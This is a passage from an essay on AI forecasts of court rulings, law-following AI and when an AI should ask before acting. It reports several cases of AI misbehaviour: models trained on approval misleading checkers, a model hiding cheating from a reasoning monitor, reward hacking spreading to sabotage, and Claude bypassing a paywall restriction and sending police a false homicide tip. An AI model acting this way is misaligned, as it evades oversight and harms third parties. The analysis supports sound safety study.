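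In Priest and Klein's model, early notice leads to settlement only if it narrows the disagreement between the parties. Suppose the notice lowers both sides' estimates by five points in the $100,000 case. Every acceptable settlement falls by $5,000, but the gap between the estimates stays the same. A deal becomes more likely if the two sides had been counting on different panels.

The Supreme Court can't use this method, since all nine justices normally sit. It could publish more unsigned opinions, which would give models less to learn about each justice's reasoning. Some European courts have gone further. The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single unsigned judgment with no dissents, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court published no dissents until 1971. When a court publishes only the result, a model has one outcome per case to learn from, compared with the up to nine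 votes per case that the Experience Model used. But a court that hides its disagreements may also decide differently, and the public loses the dissenters' reasons. Stiglitz points out that an unsigned opinion can still be fully explained, unlike many of the Supreme Court's emergency orders.

Naming the panel late seems the least harmful of these measures. It stops parties from settling or delaying to avoid particular judges, and leaves a full public record for anyone checking later whether judges treat similar people alike. But it gives lawyers less time to prepare for the judges they will face.

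### Does prediction slow legal change?

In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court allowed racial segregation as long as facilities were "separate but equal". The Court rejected that doctrine for public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954). Thurgood Marshall, who argued for the Black families, had doubted that a majority would overrule *Plessy*, and Stiglitz thinks a predictive model would probably have forecast a loss too. If litigants dropped every case with such a forecast, courts would rarely get the chance to change their minds. Stiglitz worries more about smaller cases, in which courts adjust the law bit by bit, and about the loss of published opinions explaining what the law requires.

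One argument for predictability is that people can obey the law only if they can tell in advance what it requires. In a story by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, the subjects of a king named Rex complain that they need to know the rules beforehand to act on them. A company that can foresee liability may take precautions, and parties who settle save the cost of a trial. But this benefit depends on good forecasts for ordinary conduct, and the contested cases used to train a model include little of it.

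The settlement arithmetic suggests that forecasts are least likely to deter litigants like those in *Brown*, who want a precedent, and that smaller cases are more at risk of disappearing. Suppose both sides in the same $100,000 dispute agree that the plaintiff has a 10% chance of winning. An ordinary plaintiff settles. But a campaigning group that values a favorable precedent at $500,000 won't accept less than $40,000 (10% of $500,000, less the $10,000 saved by not going to trial), and the defendant still won't pay more than $20,000. The case goes to trial even though everyone expects the plaintiff to lose.

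A defendant that faces many similar claims may also want to avoid a bad precedent. If losing would cost it $500,000 in all, it will pay up to $60,000 to settle with an ordinary plaintiff. A good forecasting tool would help it find the cases most likely to change the law against it and pay to keep them out of court.

Fewer rulings would also mean less data for the next model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the general problem as a cycle in which developers release a model, the world changes in response, and they need a new model that works in the changed world. Stiglitz suggests that the cycle could partly correct itself in law. As forecasts get worse, parties misjudge their chances more often, so more disputes reach the courts and produce new rulings to learn from. He sees no guarantee that the resulting balance would be healthy.

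## How should an AI system use a forecast of how it will be judged?

Litigants and lawyers already act on forecasts of rulings. An AI system that files forms, negotiates contracts or moves money for someone could also forecast how a court or regulator would judge each action it could take, and choose accordingly. Whether it should do so depends partly on how accurate such forecasts are and partly on an older question about what it means to follow the law.

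### Holmes's bad man and Hart's reply

Holmes's definition of law as prophecies comes from his 1897 lecture "The Path of the Law", in which he also advised anyone who wants to know the law, and nothing else, to look at it as a bad man would. The bad man doesn't care about right and wrong but wants to avoid fines and prison, so he needs to predict what the courts will do to him. For Holmes, a duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it. Someone who thinks that way and gets a better offer will take it and pay the damages, which is what GPT-5 advised every time in the contract experiment described earlier.

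Holmes may not have meant this as a full theory of law. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that later generations read their own ideas into the lecture, and that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions. Alschuler (1997), in *The Descending Trail*, worries that people who adopt the bad man's outlook get used to assuming that a law is not really a law if it is easy to evade, and see nothing wrong with exploiting loopholes because they expect everyone else to.

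The best-known reply came from the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart thought the prediction theory described the law only as an outsider sees it. Someone who watched a road long enough could predict that cars will probably stop when the light turns red. The drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop, not as evidence about what cars will do. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. It doesn't require moral approval, since a driver can accept the traffic rules as a guide and still think some of them silly.

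Hart's objection is strongest for judges. A judge can't decide a case by forecasting her own ruling, because there is nothing to forecast until she has reasons to rule one way. The bad man can predict what officials will do only because they don't decide by prediction themselves.

### What each view looks like as a design

A developer could build either view into an AI system. A forecasting system estimates how likely an adverse ruling is for each possible action and how bad it would be, then picks the action with the best expected result. A rule-following system works out which actions the rules allow and chooses only among those.

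Suppose a benefits office must give people 30 days' notice before it stops their payments, and an AI system handles the cases. Giving notice costs the office an extra month's payment, say $400. If the office skips the notice, 2% of people will appeal, all of them will win, and each appeal will cost the office $2,000, so skipping costs $40 per case on average. The forecasting design skips the notice and the rule-following design sends it. A better forecaster wouldn't help, because the forecast in this example is already perfectly accurate. Breaking the rule is cheaper because the other 98% of people never appeal.

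The two designs can also differ when an action is lawful but likely to fail. Some US immigration judges have denied nearly every asylum claim they heard. A system that acted only on the predicted ruling might advise a refugee with a strong claim not to file it, while one that followed the rules would help her file.

The rule-following design still needs forecasts when the law is unclear, because how courts are likely to read a rule is good evidence of what the rule requires. For example, a system advising police on phone location records before *Chatrie* would have used a forecast of that ruling to work out what the law was, whereas the bad man would have used it to work out the consequences of breaking the law.

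### Proposals for law-following AI

John Nay made an early case for teaching law to AI systems in *Law Informs Code* (2022). Nay starts from the problem that nobody can write down in advance everything an AI system should and shouldn't do. Legislators and parties to a contract have the same problem, and lawyers have developed tools for it, such as broad standards that people can apply to unforeseen situations. Nay is more interested in law as a way for people to communicate their goals and values than as a threat of punishment, so the proposal is closer to Hart's view of law than to Holmes's.

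*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should impose duties on AI agents themselves and require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders. It covers future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and focuses on those that work for governments. It uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its principal (the person or body it works for) without regard to the law, and compares the henchman to Holmes's bad man, because it would obey a law only when it expected the trouble for its principal to outweigh the benefit of breaking that law.

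The usual alternative is to hold developers, deployers or users liable for what their agents do. O'Keefe and colleagues support liability too, but they think it is too weak in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. Human officials also have a personal reason to refuse an illegal order, since they could be prosecuted, whereas an AI henchman's main reason would be to protect the person giving the order.

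They also point out that the law doesn't rely on punishment alone to control other powerful artificial bodies:

- An employee or other agent has a duty to obey only lawful instructions.
- States charter corporations only for lawful purposes, and in extreme cases a court can dissolve a corporation that keeps breaking the law.
- Directors who intentionally make a company break the law violate their own duty of good faith.
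- Soldiers have a duty to refuse some unlawful orders, and people with felony convictions generally can't join the FBI or the armed forces.

Earlier scholars of legal compliance by computers mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and court decisions directly, and future agents could consult a lawyer in hard cases. They leave open whether an AI system could truly hold Hart's internal point of view. For their purposes, it is enough that developers can design one to act as if it did. Although many people behave like the bad man, no one has to deploy an AI agent that does.

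In August 2025 more than forty scholars of law, computer science and related fields met to discuss the idea. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records their discussions without claiming a consensus. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) defines a broader field, "legal alignment", which covers designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. It presents law as a way both to decide how an AI system ought to behave and to get it to behave that way. Legal alignment is meant to add to other ways of making AI safe.

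### Objections to law-following AI

One objection is that few laws are worth building into AI systems. In the comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, an early post by O'Keefe, a reader argued that an AI system that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. O'Keefe replied that he wasn't proposing that AI should follow every law, and that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than ones that ignored it. The objection also leaves open whose preferences the system follows. The 2025 article calls a system that faithfully serves one official's preferences a henchman, and the law matters most when that official wants something illegal.

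Laws can also be unjust, as segregation laws were. The 2025 proposal partly avoids this problem because it specifies which orders an agent must refuse but doesn't require it to carry out every lawful one. It also wouldn't stop an agent from helping someone challenge a law in court, as the plaintiffs in *Brown* successfully challenged school segregation.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts much of the legal side of the proposal but doubts the technical side. She finds existing parallels for giving AI agents legal duties without full legal personhood, including a type of entity in Spanish law. Her main worry is that a system could appear law-abiding in tests and then behave differently when supervision is weaker. Nothing in the legal argument rules this out, and O'Keefe and his co-authors themselves say that AI agents won't follow the law by default. Until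 developers can reliably detect such behavior, "law-following" is a goal that no one can certify a system has met.

### When is it worth asking first?

An AI system that isn't sure whether a rule allows something can often ask its user or a lawyer, and sometimes the regulator. The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission issue no-action letters, which tell a company that they would not recommend enforcement against a planned transaction. The Internal Revenue Service issues private letter rulings, which tell a taxpayer how it will tax a planned transaction. Such an answer is better than a forecast, but getting one takes time and money.

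Let p be the chance of an adverse ruling if the system acts without asking, c the cost of that ruling, and a the cost of asking. Acting without asking costs p × c on average, and asking costs a. So acting without asking is better only if

p × c < a, or p < a / c

If asking costs 2 and an adverse ruling costs 200, p has to be below 1%.

Whether this rule is any good depends on what p and c include. If p is the chance that someone complains and wins, the system makes the same calculation as the benefits office. p should instead be the chance that the court or regulator would rule against the action if it knew all the facts, and c should include harm to other people as well as the penalty.

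The rule also assumes that the person the system asks always gives the right answer. If that person catches only half of the actions that would lead to an adverse ruling, asking is worth half as much and the threshold doubles to 2%.

### Three hundred forecasts without an error

Before a system can rely on a forecast that p is below 1%, someone has to check that such forecasts are right more than 99% of the time. A forecaster that is wrong 1% of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of making no errors in n forecasts, and this chance falls below 5% when n reaches 299. So it takes about 300 forecasts without an error to conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

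The number grows in proportion to the cost of a mistake. Here the cost of asking is 2 throughout, and a Supreme Court term has 57 rulings:

| Cost of an adverse ruling | p must be below | Error-free forecasts needed | Supreme Court terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | about 30 | half a term |
| 200 | 1% | about 300 | just over 5 |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 53 |

So forecasts can be tested well enough to rely on when mistakes are cheap, and hardly at all when they are expensive.

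The numbers in the last column are also too low, because they count every ruling in a term, while a forecaster is confident about only some of them. The Experience Model made no errors in the 14 or so cases where its confidence was 75% or more, but that shows only that its error rate there is probably below 19%. At 14 such cases a term, it would take 21 terms to reach 300. But the system needs forecasts made with 99% confidence, and the model would make fewer than one of those a term if its probabilities follow the bell curve that Stiglitz describes.

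A forecaster that is accurate enough will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of making 300 forecasts without an error. After one error, it would need about 475 forecasts in total, with no further errors, to support the same bound.

A forecaster of a busy agency could collect 300 results in days, but the agency's pattern of decisions can change over time. Asylum grant rates have fallen so far since 2021 that a perfect forecasting record from that year would have been little guide to 2026. A test on old cases is also little guide to forecasts about ordinary conduct, which rarely leads to a ruling.

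Mistakes by AI systems may also happen all at once. If thousands of copies of one system misread a new rule in the same way, a 1% error rate can mean that nothing goes wrong for months and then every copy makes the same mistake on the same day. The average harm is the same as if one action in a hundred went wrong at random, but the 300 forecasts would probably all have come from the months without mistakes.

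Forecasts are still useful, because one kind of error is much worse than the other. If a forecast wrongly predicts trouble, the system asks an unnecessary question, a loss of 2. If it wrongly predicts no trouble, the resulting mistake is a loss of 200. A fairly poor forecaster is therefore good enough to justify stopping to ask, but a system should rely on a forecast to skip asking only if the forecaster is extremely good and has a long record.

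### Predicted approval as a training target

Developers could also use forecasts in training, by rewarding an AI system for actions that a model of the judge predicts the judge would approve. Stiglitz instead trained the Experience Model to predict votes accurately, whether they were votes to affirm or to reverse. A system rewarded for predicted approval has an incentive to find actions that get a favorable forecast, either because they are good or because they are bad and the forecaster misjudges them.

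An error rate that would be tolerable in a forecast used once can be disastrous when the forecast is a training target, because training searches for any plan that scores well, including unacceptable plans that the forecaster wrongly clears. Suppose the forecaster wrongly clears one unacceptable plan in a hundred. If a system proposes a single unacceptable plan, the chance that it gets through is 1%. If the system tries a hundred and keeps whichever scores best, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%, assuming the errors are independent. Training then rewards each success, which makes similar plans more likely in future.

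There is good evidence that training a system on approval can make it worse at its job. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users had approved of individual answers, but their ratings helped produce behavior that OpenAI and many users did not want.

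Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models on human approval, using difficult reading questions and programming tasks, and then had people check the answers under time pressure. After the training, the models were no better at getting the answers right, but the checkers accepted their wrong answers more often. A court has more time than those checkers did, but a regulator that reviews thousands of filings may not.

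The judge can also be an AI model. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, used one language model to read another's written reasoning and penalized the second model in training when the reasoning showed an intention to cheat. With too much of this training, the second model learned to satisfy the monitor by no longer showing the intention in its reasoning, but it still cheated at a significant rate.

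Anthropic found that learning to cheat in one setting can affect a model's behavior elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes the company's November 2025 paper on reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task properly. An experimental model learned to cheat in real coding environments that Anthropic had used to develop Claude. It then also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. When the researchers told a model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the other bad behavior mostly disappeared. Since the cheating was the same in both cases, this suggests that what spread was a habit of breaking rules for reward. Alschuler had the same fear about people who come to see the law as the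 bad man does.

Anthropic still treats the problem as unresolved. In August 2026, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* named motivated reasoning and the harmful pursuit of narrow tasks as concerns, and pointed to early research on reward seeking, in which a model acts to get a high training score.

The judges in these experiments were users, hired checkers, automated tests and another language model, and no experiment used forecasts of a court or regulator as the reward. A forecast of a judge would probably be a worse target than the judge, because the system could exploit the forecaster's mistakes as well as the judge's. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the forecast out of training and using it only as a check before the system acts.

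### Failing the task

A fixed rule that no forecast can override avoids much of this difficulty. In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around a rule (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

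This treats a workaround as infinitely bad in the decision rule, so no value of p is low enough to justify one. As a result, the model will sometimes fail a task when the person in charge would gladly have lifted the restriction. But if the model reports why it stopped, that person can lift the restriction and run the task again, which has the same effect as asking for permission but takes longer.

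Microsoft hadn't used the draft in training when it published it, so there is no evidence yet about how well its models will follow the rule. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company was asking for feedback. Developers can also enforce such a rule from outside the model. Anthropic built a classifier to detect a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

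### The false tip in Philadelphia

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by federal, state and local agencies in the US. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these actions into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing limits in a tool for fetching web pages. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

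One of the cases involved vote counts from Georgia. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that the totals were public, but the state's dashboard normally charged for the data, and Claude requested a token and queried it without a person's authorization. Claude didn't access or change any voter registration records. A rule like Microsoft's would have covered this case, because the model should have stopped at the restriction.

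The false tip to the Philadelphia police is a harder case, because no instruction forbade it. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submission, in which Claude claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

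A system with the forecasting design would have had almost no evidence to use, because courts and police departments had no record of dealing with an AI model that sent in an invented tip during a test. A system that followed the law could have applied a Pennsylvania statute that makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offense when you know you have none. It is unsettled how that statute applies to an AI model or its developer, but a system designed to act like a law-abiding person can follow it without waiting for an answer.

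The police reaction would also have been hard to forecast from rulings, because it wasn't a ruling and was only partly about the tip. The department had treated the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation. It called the two months that Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable", a complaint that The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also reports. Police added that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). So a forecast that the tip wouldn't damage an investigation would have been accurate but would have missed what the police cared about.

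The agency's view mattered to Anthropic even though no court was involved. The company notified each agency concerned and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

When there are no past rulings, no forecasts have been tested, and the evidence can't rule out any value of p up to 100%. Under the decision rule, the system should then ask whenever a mistake would be worse than asking. Asking a person about every form on every randomly chosen page would have been slow, but Anthropic could have told the model before the test began not to submit any.
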